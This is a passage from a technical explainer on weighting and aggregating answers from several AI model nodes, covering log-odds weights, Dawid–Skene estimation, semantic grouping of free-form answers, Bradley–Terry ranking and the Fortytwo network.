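With fewer control tasks, fitted weights can be worse than equal ones. Suppose each of the seven nodes did only 10 control tasks and got the same share right as before, so their scores were 9, 8, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 5. Seven identical nodes would differ by about this much through luck alone. The table shows how often three kinds of vote between two answers would be right if the differences were real, and if every node's true accuracy were 70%. The shrunk weights use a Beta(7, 3) prior for every node, and the calculation assumes independent errors.

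| Weights | Differences are real | Differences are luck |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88% | 87% |
| Log-odds of the raw shares | 93% | 82% |
| Log-odds after shrinkage | 92% | 85% |

Shrinkage loses less than one point if the differences are real and recovers about three if they are due to chance. Equal weights are still best when the differences are due to chance, and they require no control tasks.

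Berend and Kontorovich compared such rules in simulations with five voters. A simpler alternative to log-odds weights is the estimated accuracy minus one half, which is always finite. When the simulation drew accuracies at random between 0 and 1, unshrunk log-odds weights needed about 60 test questions per voter to outperform this simpler rule. The Beta-based weights did better than both throughout. The simpler rule also gives strong voters less of an advantage. In the vote on the boiler, it gives A and B 0.4 + 0.3 and their opponents 0.1 + 0.6, an exact tie.

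Small errors in the weights usually do little harm. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (2022) finds that small differences between estimated and true reliability don't affect accuracy, and it proves a linear bound on the loss from using estimates. Overestimating a source's reliability usually does more harm than underestimating it, which is another reason to be cautious with newcomers.

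### Nodes that are worse than chance

On a two-answer question, a node that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote for yes counts as evidence for no. Liu and Etesami illustrate how useful this can be with two voters, one right 60% of the time and the other 10%. Following the first gives 60% accuracy, but doing the opposite of the second gives 90%.

A node that scores 4 out of 10 may have been unlucky, and reversing its votes would throw away good information. A dishonest operator could also fail the control tasks deliberately, then vote for the right answer on live tasks so that the reversed votes push the result toward a wrong one. Votes on open-ended work can't be reversed in the same way, since a bad lease summary has no opposite. Setting negative weights to zero seems the safer default. Ai and colleagues likewise suggest excluding models that do worse than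 random guessing.

### Weighted medians for numerical ratings

Sometimes the nodes give numbers, such as a rating of how risky a lease is for the tenant. A single extreme rating can distort the mean. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models rate medical answers for seven kinds of harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the median, or middle, rating for each kind. If one model gives 0.6 and the other four give 0.1, the mean is 0.2 but the median is still 0.1. This matters because models use scales differently. One of the five gave social-harm ratings about twice the panel's mean.

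To take the nodes' records into account, the organiser can use a weighted median. It sorts the ratings *s<sub>i</sub>* from lowest to highest and adds up the weights until they reach half the total:

$$\text{weighted median}=\min\Big\{v:\sum_{i:\,s_i\le v}w_i\ \ge\ \tfrac12\sum_i w_i\Big\}$$

Suppose the seven nodes rate a lease's risk out of 10: C gives 3, D, E and F give 4, B gives 6, A gives 7 and G gives 9. The plain median is 4. The two-answer weights total 6.53, half of which is 3.27. The weights of C, D, E and F add up to only 2.95, and adding B's brings the sum to 4.33, so the weighted median is 6.

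Log-odds weights have no special justification here, because their derivation assumes that answers are either right or wrong. Weighting each node by how close its past ratings were to a lawyer's would make more sense. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa propose weights based on past agreement with human judgments, but they used an unweighted median in their experiments.

A median protects against a few extreme ratings but not against a mistake most raters share. In one case from the study, a model diagnosed typhoid fever in a girl who had returned from Indonesia. Four of the five raters gave the answer 0.5 or more for informational harm, which was enough to flag it as critical. Her symptoms were typical of typhoid, so those four may well have been wrong.

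### Changing the weights after each marked task

The methods so far set weights from a batch of control tasks. Online weighting instead updates them whenever the organiser learns a correct answer. The classic method comes from Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. As the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets it out, it works like this:

1. Give every node a weight of 1.
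2. On each task, choose the answer with the greater total weight.
3. When the correct answer is known, multiply the weight of every node that was wrong by 1 − ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

A short argument limits how many mistakes the vote can make. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong answer, so the total shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε/2. The total starts at *N*, the number of nodes, so after *M* mistakes it is at most *N*(1 − ε/2)<sup>*M*</sup>. But the total can't be smaller than the weight of the best node, which is (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> if that node has made *m* mistakes. Combining the two gives

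$$M\le\frac{m\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}+\ln N}{\ln\frac{2}{2-\varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 1/2, this is about 2.41(*m* + log<sub>2</sub> *N*). If A is the best of seven nodes and makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, the vote makes at most 247. The textbook's best choice of ε is the square root of (ln *N*)/*m*, which is about 0.14 here and lowers the limit to 234. But the organiser would have to know *m* in advance to choose it. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a version for more than two answers has the same mistake bound.

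The bound holds even if nodes copy one another, change models or deliberately give wrong answers, because it doesn't require independence or constant accuracy. But it is a much weaker guarantee than the log-odds calculation gives. The limit of 234 mistakes is far more than following A would produce, although the vote will usually do much better than this worst case.

A deeper problem is that the weights eventually concentrate on one node. After 50 tasks with ε = 1/2, A has made 5 mistakes and has a weight of 1/32, while B has made 10 and has a weight of 1/1024. A then outweighs the other six combined, so the vote loses the accuracy they could add. Liu and Etesami make a similar criticism of EXP4, a later online algorithm that is guaranteed to converge to the best single expert, even when a committee would do better.

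Liu and Etesami propose two algorithms that look for the best committee instead. One gives every model an equal vote and tracks a confidence interval for each model's accuracy. When one model's interval falls entirely below another's, the algorithm removes the weaker models if the committee would be at least as accurate without them. The other algorithm keeps every model and adjusts the weights. In each round it takes an optimistic estimate of each model's accuracy, computes the weights that would make the vote most accurate, holds the vote, and updates its estimates after learning whether each model's answer was correct. For both algorithms, they prove that the average shortfall from the best committee shrinks towards zero over time, under some assumptions about the models' accuracies.

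The tests used nine open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On school maths problems, the models' accuracies ranged from 8% to 93%. Voting with the learned weights reached 92.7%, the same as the best single model, phi-4, while a general-purpose online algorithm reached only 60.4%. On common-sense questions, the elimination algorithm reached 80.5%, compared with 78.9% for phi-4. On yes-or-no questions, the weighted vote had reached only 67.5% by the end of the run, below phi-4's 71.6%, although the best possible weights would have given 76.3%. The paper assumes that the models err independently, so real committees may gain less.

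Finding the weights requires considering every combination of right and wrong nodes. Seven nodes have only 128 combinations, but each added node doubles the number. Marking the answers is a greater obstacle for the lease network. The maths experiment with nine models used marks for every model's answer in each of 10,000 rounds. If a lawyer needs an hour per lease, marking 10,000 leases would take about five years of full-time work.

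## Estimating reliability from agreement alone

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate how reliable several observers are when nobody knows the right answers. Their method needs only a record of who gave which answer. The lease network could use it to estimate its nodes' reliability from thousands of live leases that no lawyer has marked.

### Why agreement is informative

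Suppose two nodes answer many yes-or-no questions and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if A is right 90% of the time and B 80%, they agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions. Let *s* be a node's accuracy doubled minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Let *c* be the same transformation of the rate at which two nodes agree. Then *c* for any pair is the product of their two values of *s*. Three nodes give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for A is

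$$s_A^2=\frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}$$

If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, the values of *c* are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Without any marked answers, this gives *s*<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> = 0.64, so *s*<sub>A</sub> is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%.

But *s*<sub>A</sub> could also be −0.8, because three nodes with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would agree exactly as often as three with 90%, 80% and 60%. The votes alone can't rule this out, so an assumption is needed. According to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014), researchers typically assume that every worker is right at least half the time, or that the average worker is, or that one particular worker is.

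With three or more options the mirror image disappears, because wrong answers scatter and right ones don't. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* proves that the pattern of answers then determines every node's accuracy, even if all the nodes do worse than random guessing. The proof needs at least three nodes whose accuracy differs from guessing. It also assumes conditionally independent errors, wrong answers spread evenly over the other options, and the same accuracy on every question. With *K* options, node *k*'s accuracy is

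$$p_k=\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K-2}\cdot\frac{T_{ijk}}{T_{ij}}$$

where *i* and *j* are two other nodes that aren't guessing. To find *T<sub>ij</sub>*, score each option 1 if a node chose it and 0 if not, subtract 1/*K*, multiply the two nodes' scores, add up the products over the options and average over the questions. *T<sub>ijk</sub>* does the same with three nodes. With two options *K* − 2 is zero, and the formula breaks down.

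### The two alternating steps

Dawid and Skene's method uses all the votes at once instead of three nodes at a time. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes the original model as giving each worker a table with the probability of each response given each possible true answer. A simpler version, the "one-coin" model, treats each worker as a biased coin with a single accuracy. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) found that the one-coin model needs much milder conditions on the number of items than the full model does.

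The procedure is an example of expectation-maximisation, or EM. It starts with a guess at every node's accuracy and then alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current accuracies to calculate how probable each answer is on each task.
2. Set each node's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.

Suppose three nodes output yes or no for whether the tenant pays for the boiler in each of five leases. The organiser starts by assuming that each node is right 70% of the time and that yes and no are equally common. The last column shows the result of the first step.

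| Lease | A | B | C | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 93% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 70% |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 30% |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | 70% |
| 5 | no | no | no | 7% |

The second step estimates each node's accuracy by averaging the probabilities of its answers. A's five answers have probabilities of 93%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 93%, which average 79%. The averages for B and C are 71% and 63%. In the next round, these new estimates raise the probability of yes on lease 2 from 70% to 84%, because A and B, the two nodes with the highest estimated accuracy, both voted for it. On lease 4, where B disagreed, the probability of yes rises only to 72%.

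After many more rounds, the estimates settle at 100% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C, so the method in effect treats A's answers as the correct ones. Five leases are far too few to justify that. In practice, organisers would use hundreds and keep the estimates away from 0% and 100%.

The answers to control tasks are held fixed. If lease 4 is a control and a lawyer has determined that its answer is no, its probability of yes stays at zero in every round. The first round then gives 65% for A, 85% for B and 49% for C, which reverses the order of A and B. Known answers matter most in very small pools. With two nodes, for example, the agreement rate is a single number, which is not enough to determine two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fitted a Dawid–Skene model to two AI classifiers and used 400 human-labelled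 items to set its starting values.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, compared this joint estimate with the simpler approach of scoring workers on control items alone, using numerical estimates such as prices. The square-root rule for the number of controls applies to the simpler approach. For the joint estimate, the best number of controls is roughly the number of items each worker answers divided by the square root of the total number of items. With 2,500 items and 100 answers per worker, that is 2 controls instead of 10. The two rules give the same number if every worker answers every item, as the seven nodes do. Liu and colleagues also warn that the joint estimate may perform poorly if the model's assumptions are wrong.

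### A jury of nine small models

*A Jury, Not an Electorate*, by Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, directly tests whether agreement can replace an answer key for language models. They pooled nine models with up to 3 billion parameters, whose individual accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%. They split 1,440 multiple-choice questions and 120 school maths problems in half in ten different ways. For each split, they estimated the weights on one half and tested the vote on the other.

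They also compared three kinds of evidence from each model. The first was a single answer. The second was the distribution of eight answers to the same question, so a model that answered B five times and C three times gave five-eighths of its vote to B and three-eighths to C. The third was the most common of the eight answers, which tested whether any gain came only from asking more often. The table shows the percentage of questions each combination got right.

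| Evidence from each model | Equal weights | Weights from marked answers | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Most common of eight answers | 63.1 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Distribution of eight answers | 71.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

A plain majority vote scored 12 points below the best single model, which scored 75.0%. Using each model's distribution of answers instead of a single answer raised the equal-weight vote by 8.4 points. Almost none of that gain came from having more answers, since using each model's most common answer out of eight did no better than using a single answer. Weighting the models then added 5.5 points. The size of each gain depends on the order. If weighting is applied first, to single answers, it adds 9.3 points and the distributions then add only 4.6.

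Weights estimated without an answer key did as well as weights fitted to marked answers. They scored about 0.6 points higher, but this difference is indistinguishable from noise once the analysis allows for refitting (95% interval −0.6 to +2.0). This doesn't prove that the two methods are equivalent, but estimating weights without a key is useful even if it performs slightly worse, because it saves marking hundreds of questions.

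The improvement over majority voting came mostly from questions where at least one model had the right answer but it wasn't the clear favourite. On these questions, a third of the total, majority voting got 6.2% right and the agreement-based weights got 55.5%. The improvement over the best single model was narrower, coming mainly from the maths problems, where that model was weak and the pool did 20 points better. On the two largest sets of questions, which made up three-quarters of the total, the pool only matched it.

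The probabilities that come with these verdicts are much too high. The pool's average confidence in its chosen answer was 0.991, but it was right only 76.9% of the time. This is partly because the calculation treats eight answers from one model as eight independent pieces of evidence. Counting them as one lowers the average confidence to 0.917, still far too high. Shared errors probably explain much of the remaining excess. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than independence predicts, whether or not they came from the same family. Rozza and colleagues tried adding a shared temptation to the model of each question, but with distributions this made the vote 0.4 to 0.6 points less accurate.

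The same overconfidence occurs with human raters. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to two collections of people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The method assigned a label with more than 99% certainty to 92% of the items in one collection and 98% in the other. Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one true label, so it treats disagreement as error even though people can reasonably disagree about whether a conversation is safe.

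EM can also settle on a badly wrong solution. With one answer per model, starting every accuracy estimate at 60% led to the 72.3% in the table, but starting at 30% led to a vote that was right less than 10% of the time. The bad solution fitted the votes better by the algorithm's measure. Small pools are especially prone to this. When Rozza and colleagues counted each distribution as one piece of evidence, EM reached a badly wrong solution for 58 of the 84 possible three-model pools.

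An organiser can usually detect a collapse without marked answers by checking how often the weighted vote matches the most popular answer. In one of the ten splits, the two matched on an average of 17% of questions in the collapsed pools and 67% in the others. Flagging pools below 40% would have caught 54 of the 58 collapsed pools, with 2 false alarms.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Weights can't help much if most people believe the same falsehood. To address this, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017 to ask people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 60% of a crowd thinks Sydney is Australia's capital and 40% correctly says Canberra. The first group expects 85% of people to say Sydney. The second group knows that this is a common mistake and expects 70%. The average prediction is therefore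 79% for Sydney and 21% for Canberra. Canberra's actual share is 40%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models. They don't ask the models for predictions. Instead, they use past answers to calculate how often node *i* gives answer *s* when node *j* gives the answer it has just given, *a<sub>j</sub>*. With *N* nodes, the rule chooses the answer with the greatest advantage:

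$$\text{advantage}(s)=\text{votes for }s-\sum_{i}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P(A_i=s\mid A_j=a_j)$$

The sum is the expected number of votes for *s*. In their example, two nodes are always right and two flip coins. Suppose both coin-flippers give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, so the vote is tied 2–2. The good nodes always agree, so each one's answer predicts the other's, which raises the expected number of votes for the right answer to 2.33. The right answer got only 2 votes, fewer than expected, so the rule chooses the wrong one.

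The inverse rule uses the prediction that the nodes' answers would have given if each node had answered differently. In the example, this lowers the expected number of votes for the right answer to 1.67, so 2 votes are now more than expected. Over all possible votes, the inverse rule is always right, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right seven times in eight, and the original rule is right three times in four.

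Ai and colleagues prove that this order holds for the correct answer's average advantage if errors are conditionally independent and no node is worse than guessing. They explain that the original rule relies on people's tendency to underestimate how many others will give the true answer, and argue that this tendency is much weaker in language models.

In a simulation with four nodes that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the original rule scored 79.9%, majority voting 85.1% and the inverse rule 90.5%. Ideal weights would have scored 91.4%. With ten options, the gap between the inverse rule and majority voting shrank to about one percentage point.

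They then tested eight real models from four families, forming 16 committees with one model from each family. They also estimated log-odds weights in two ways that need no answer key. One finds the accuracies that best reproduce how often each pair agrees, and the other treats the inverse rule's verdicts as the answer key. Both gave the same results for the committee of the four strongest models, shown here as percentages of correct answers.

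| Task | Majority | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two replies | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Four-option exam questions | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Predicting whether a mother will listen to a health message | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The gains are real but small, and on the exam questions the best single model beat every vote. The original rule did better than the theorem suggests. It beat majority voting in 15 of the 16 committees on the first task, but in no committee on the exam questions. The real models' errors weren't independent, so the proof is only a rough guide to which rule will do better.

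Every method still did poorly when models made the same mistake. On 13,886 exam questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7% and the estimated weights 24.8%.

Rozza and colleagues ran the same methods on their own multiple-choice questions. The inverse rule scored 68.9%, and the two versions of estimated weights scored 71.3% and 71.6%, close to the 72.4% from their own method with single answers. Both versions ranked the nine models almost perfectly, which is enough to choose the best node. But they overestimated every model's accuracy, by 14 and 10 percentage points on average, so their estimates aren't enough to set a trust score.

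### Three nodes that always agree

If D, E and F, the three copies in the lease network, always give the same answer while the other nodes err independently, their agreement will count as evidence of near-perfect accuracy under this method. This is because two independent nodes can agree on every question only if both are always right or both are always wrong.

The three-node formula can give different accuracies for the same node, depending on which other two nodes are used. With enough two-option leases, D agrees with A on 66% of them and with B on 62%. The formula correctly gives D an accuracy of 70% when applied to A, B and D, but gives it 100% when applied to A, D and E.

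EM uses all seven nodes, and the copies dominate. If every node starts at 70%, the first round raises D, E and F to 87%. The estimates eventually reach these values:

| Node | True accuracy | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 66% |
| B | 80% | 62% |
| C | 60% | 54% |
| D, E, F | 70% | 100% |
| G | 50% | 50% |

The estimate for each of A, B, C and G is just how often it agrees with D. The weighted vote now always follows D and is right on 70% of leases, which is worse than the 76% an unweighted majority would get. A weighted vote that used the true accuracies and counted the three copies as one node would be right on 91%.

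The inverse rule has the same weakness. In the example with four nodes, if the two perfect nodes were copies of one coin-flipping model, the agreement rates would not change and the rule would choose the copies' answer every time. Simpler scores can fail the same way. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) proposes adjusting the trust in evaluator nodes by how far their scores deviate from the others', as a lighter alternative to Dawid–Skene. If enough of the evaluators were copies, an honest evaluator would lose trust for deviating from them.

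*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) uses contradictions like the one between 70% and 100% to detect dependence without an answer key. If D and E were independent, their agreement with A and B would imply that they agree with each other on 58% of leases. They agree on 100%, so they are not independent. The method calculates a score for every pair from many such comparisons, groups the nodes that seem to depend on one another, and fits the Dawid–Skene model in two stages, first within the groups and then between them.

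Jaffe and colleagues tested their method on programs that detect cancer mutations, with about a hundred programs in each dataset. In three datasets, its error rates were 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%. A method that assumed independence had error rates of 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3%, and majority voting had 2.8%, 4.0% and 4.3%. In simulations with 20 classifiers, their method nearly matched the best possible result when no more than six classifiers belonged to one dependent group. With larger groups, it was worse at identifying the group. A pool where most nodes are copies would therefore be hard for this method.

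### What control tasks can repair

Control tasks can correct the copies' estimated accuracies, but only if the organiser uses them properly. D, E and F each got 35 of 50 controls right, so scoring them on controls alone gives 70%. If the organiser instead combines the 50 controls with 2,500 unmarked leases in a joint estimate, D still looks perfect on the unmarked leases, and its estimated accuracy rises to (35 + 2,500)/2,550, or 99%. Controls are good at ruling out a mirror-image solution, but they can't offset a much larger amount of misleading agreement. When copying is possible, scores from controls alone are safer, and agreement is more useful for finding suspicious pairs.

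Even with accurate scores, the vote counts one model three times. Using the true accuracies, the weighted vote is right on 90% of leases, only about a point lower than if it counted the copies once. The effect on its confidence is larger. If B, D, E and F vote yes while A and C vote no, the weights imply a 79% chance that yes is right. Counting the copies once lowers that to 41%, so no is the better answer.

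The organiser can also use controls to estimate how much to trust the vote as a whole. If verdicts with 99% confidence are right on 77% of controls, the organiser can report 77% instead. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* found that a small set of marked answers is usually more useful for correcting the scores of a whole panel of AI judges than for selecting the most accurate judges. The correction holds only for tasks like the controls, and it doesn't identify which confident verdicts are wrong.

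Every method here also needs a way to tell when two nodes give the same answer. Ai and colleagues leave finding the best weights for open-ended questions as an unsolved problem.

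## Voting on free-form answers

If an organiser asks seven nodes who pays when the boiler breaks, it will probably get seven differently worded answers. If it groups only identical texts, each text gets one node's vote. Node A, which has the largest weight, then always wins a weighted vote, even if the other six nodes all give the opposite answer. Before counting votes, the organiser has to find something that several answers can share.

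### Grouping answers by meaning

Mutual entailment is one test of whether two answers mean the same thing. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "The tenant pays for all repairs" entails "the tenant pays for boiler repairs", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two differ in meaning. When two answers entail each other, the organiser puts them in one group and adds up their nodes' weights. A small language model trained to detect entailment can check each pair.

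The method comes from research on catching models that make things up. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) credits the grouping algorithm to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). They ask one model the same question several times, group its answers by meaning and calculate the semantic entropy. In its simplest form this is

$$SE=-\sum_{c} P(c)\ln P(c)$$

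where *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Seven answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, a 4–2–1 split gives 0.96, and seven different meanings give 1.95. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. An organiser can calculate the same number across nodes and send the leases with the highest values to a lawyer.

The other common test is a threshold on the similarity of two answers' embeddings. Suppose the nodes answer the boiler question like this, and the organiser uses their two-answer weights:

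| Answer | Nodes | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord pays. | A, C | 2.60 |
| The tenant pays. | D, E, F | 2.54 |
| The tenant pays if the tenant caused the fault. | B | 1.39 |
| The lease doesn't say. | G | 0 |

If the second and third answers have a similarity of 0.88 and every other pair scores below 0.8, a threshold of 0.9 merges nothing and "the landlord pays" wins narrowly. A threshold of 0.85 merges B with D, E and F, and "the tenant pays" wins by 3.93 to 2.60. This is a bad merge, since B's answer suggests that the landlord pays for ordinary wear. Requiring mutual entailment would keep B separate. A more specific question would help even more. If the organiser asked who pays when the boiler wears out, B would probably side with A and C, and "the landlord pays" would win by 3.99 to 2.54.

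The weights are also uncertain, because the formula for *K* possible answers adds ln(*K* − 1) to every node's weight and a free-form question has no fixed *K*. With the weights for four possible answers, "the tenant pays" would beat "the landlord pays" by 5.84 to 4.80, even at the stricter threshold.

Real embeddings often separate conflicting answers less clearly than in this example, because "the landlord pays" and "the tenant pays" differ by one word and concern the same subject. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting errors in answers about images, implements both kinds of grouping, and its entailment version has a filter that stops contradictory answers from merging. In both versions, if X matches Y and Y matches Z, all three end up in one group, even if X and Z don't match.

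*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* compared three automatic ways of grouping answers with a person's grouping. Two used entailment and one used embeddings, and none came first on every measure. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), 8% of 200 audited pairs that a small entailment model had merged were clearly wrong. On two sets of trivia questions, every agreement-based method was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones with entailment grouping than with exact matching, although the paper didn't test whether the bad merges were the cause. Exact matching is possible on these questions because the answers are mostly short.

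### Choosing the most central answer

The organiser can avoid drawing boundaries between groups by choosing the answer that is closest to all the others. With weights, the score of answer *i* is

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{j} w_j\,\text{similarity}(i,j)$$

where the sum includes the answer itself, with a similarity of 1. This works well when right answers resemble one another and wrong ones scatter. But a vague answer resembles everything.

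Suppose three nodes summarise a lease. A's summary is mainly about the contradiction between two clauses about the boiler, and its embedding is (1, 0). D's is mainly about the deposit, and its embedding is (0, 1). C's says that the lease sets out the usual duties and the tenant should read it carefully. This relates faintly to both subjects, so its embedding is (0.71, 0.71). Without weights, C's average similarity to the other two is 0.71, while A and D each average 0.35. With weights, C scores 2.56, A 2.48 and D 1.13, so the emptiest summary still wins, even though A's vote has more than five times the weight of C's.

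In real embeddings too, a text that lies between the others tends to be closer to all of them. The method also penalises rare discoveries. If six nodes miss the contradiction and write nearly the same summary, the node that found it will look like an outlier.

### Learning when agreement means truth

*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) combines centrality with many other kinds of evidence about each answer. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of four tests. For every answer, a program calculated the average similarity to the other answers, the similarity to their midpoint and the size of the answer's cluster. It also recorded the answer's length and wording, the model's stated confidence, its past accuracy on that test and marks for the quality of its reasoning. A separate machine-learning model learned from marked questions to predict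 which answers were right. The best version links similar answers in a network and passes information along the links, so a small group of consistent answers can outweigh a larger one.

This table shows the percentage of questions each method got right:

| Method | School maths | Science | Common sense | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.8 | 38.7 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| Best single model | 62.5 | 41.8 | 73.2 | 45.1 |
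| Learned consensus | 68.2 | 46.7 | 76.0 | 50.1 |

Kallem then removed groups of clues from a slightly weaker version, which averaged 59.1%. Removing the agreement clues, similarity and clustering, hurt most, lowering the average to 54.0%. Removing confidence and past accuracy lowered it to 55.3%. On their own, the agreement clues reached only 56.2%, barely above the 55.6% from always using the best single model.

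All four tests have fixed answers, and each final score is based on only 200 questions. One of the three models also graded the reasoning of all three, including its own. A case study describes most of the models repeating a vaccine myth while two answered cautiously. This is impossible with three models, so I would not rely on the examples.

The learned model also has to be retrained on marked questions whenever a node changes its underlying model, which is awkward in a network where operators can change models overnight.

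### Voting on separate claims

A lease summary can be right about the rent and wrong about the repairs, so voting on whole summaries loses information. The organiser can instead split each summary into single claims, group the claims by meaning, and add up the weights of the nodes that produced the claims in each group.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) groups claims in this way to measure how varied models' statements are, though it doesn't use voting. A claim joins an existing group if it and at least one member entail each other, and a second step splits groups that grow too large. To save computation, the program compares each claim only with the claims whose embeddings are most similar. For seven summaries with ten claims each, comparing every pair in both directions would take 4,830 entailment checks, but at most 1,400 are needed if each claim is compared only with its ten nearest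 neighbours.

When a node doesn't mention a claim, it is hard to know how to count its vote. Suppose all seven nodes state the rent, nodes A, B, C and G state the notice period, and only A mentions the contradiction about the boiler. The rent gets the total weight of 6.53, the notice period gets 3.99 and the contradiction gets 2.20. A rule that keeps only claims with more than half the total weight would drop the contradiction, even though it is the most useful finding. The other six nodes didn't deny the contradiction, and they may have missed it or thought it too minor to mention.

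In a second round, the organiser can turn each claim into a yes-or-no question and put it to every node, so that the log-odds weights apply directly. This also makes the task easier. For example, a node can check whether two named clauses conflict instead of having to find the conflict in a long document. Some nodes may agree with whatever the organiser suggests, so the questions should include a few false claims as controls.

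Claims that each win a majority can contradict one another. Suppose the landlord pays if the boiler is on the inventory and the fault is ordinary wear, and the tenant pays otherwise. One node accepts both conditions and concludes that the landlord pays. A second accepts only the inventory condition and a third only the wear condition, so both conclude that the tenant pays. Each condition has a 2–1 majority, and so does the conclusion that the tenant pays. A summary assembled from the winning claims would be inconsistent, although each node's answer was consistent. The organiser therefore has to count votes on the conditions and derive the conclusion from them, or count votes on the conclusion and leave out the reasons.

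### Comparing answers in pairs

Nodes can also act as judges, each reading two answers and choosing the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into a ranking. It gives each answer a positive strength π, and the probability that a judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter.

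Suppose judges compare summaries X and Y ten times, and X wins six. They compare Y and Z fifteen times, and Y wins twelve. By chance, nobody compares X with Z. Y has won 64% of its comparisons and X only 60%, but most of Y's comparisons were against Z, which is weaker. The fitted strengths are 6 for X, 4 for Y and 1 for Z, so X comes first, and the model predicts that X would beat Z 86% of the time.

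The fit uses the judges' records by multiplying each comparison by the judge's reputation. If the six choices for X came from judges with a reputation of 0.5 and the four for Y from judges with 0.9, X would score 3.0 and Y would move ahead with 3.6.

The model assumes that all the answers lie on one scale of quality. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges' preferences can be circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. If the margins are equal, the fit gives all three the same strength, which looks the same as if the judges had chosen at random. The ranking is also only relative, so one summary still ranks first even if every summary misses the contradiction.

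### The Fortytwo network

Larin and colleagues built the Fortytwo network around this model. Every node answers the question, then compares up to 3*N* random pairs of the other nodes' answers, where *N* is the total number of answers. It must write a short explanation of each choice. In a network of 35 nodes, that gives up to about six comparisons per possible pair. The network picks the winner using a Bradley–Terry fit weighted by reputation. A node's reputation then rises if its choices matched the final ranking or its own answer won, so after the entry tests, reputation depends largely on agreement with the network.

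The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Fortytwo got 85.90% right, while a majority vote among the same models got 68.69%, a difference of about 34 questions. The nodes ran the open models GLM 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B. Some copies ran at temperature 0, which makes output nearly deterministic, and others at 0.7, which makes it more varied.

Majority voting is a weak baseline. It did worse than the best single model in Kallem's experiment and in Rozza and colleagues' jury of nine. A fair comparison would be with Fortytwo's best member, but the paper's text gives no GPQA score for any of the three members. If the best one scored 80% alone, the network's gain over it would be about 6 points, compared with 17 over majority voting. The paper also compares Fortytwo with larger commercial models, including GPT-5 Thinking, which scored 85.0%, and Grok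 4, which scored 87.7%. The network therefore roughly matched the leading models of the time, but used about 40 times as much computation as a single answer.

Larin and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. These runs start from 84.9%, slightly below the headline result.

| Version | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Full system | 84.9% |
| No reputation weights | 83.2% |
| One model does all the judging | 82.4% |
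| No written explanations | 79.6% |
| One temperature for all nodes | 75.8% |

Reputation weights made the smallest difference, about three questions out of 198. Varied answers and written explanations mattered much more. With a single model as the judge, the system still scored far higher than majority voting, so most of the advantage seems to come from reading the answers instead of counting them. A judge may recognise a sound argument that it couldn't have produced.

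Adding irrelevant remarks to the questions, such as one about a cat on a roof, barely changed the network's accuracy, while five single models lost between 1.2 and 10.8 points.

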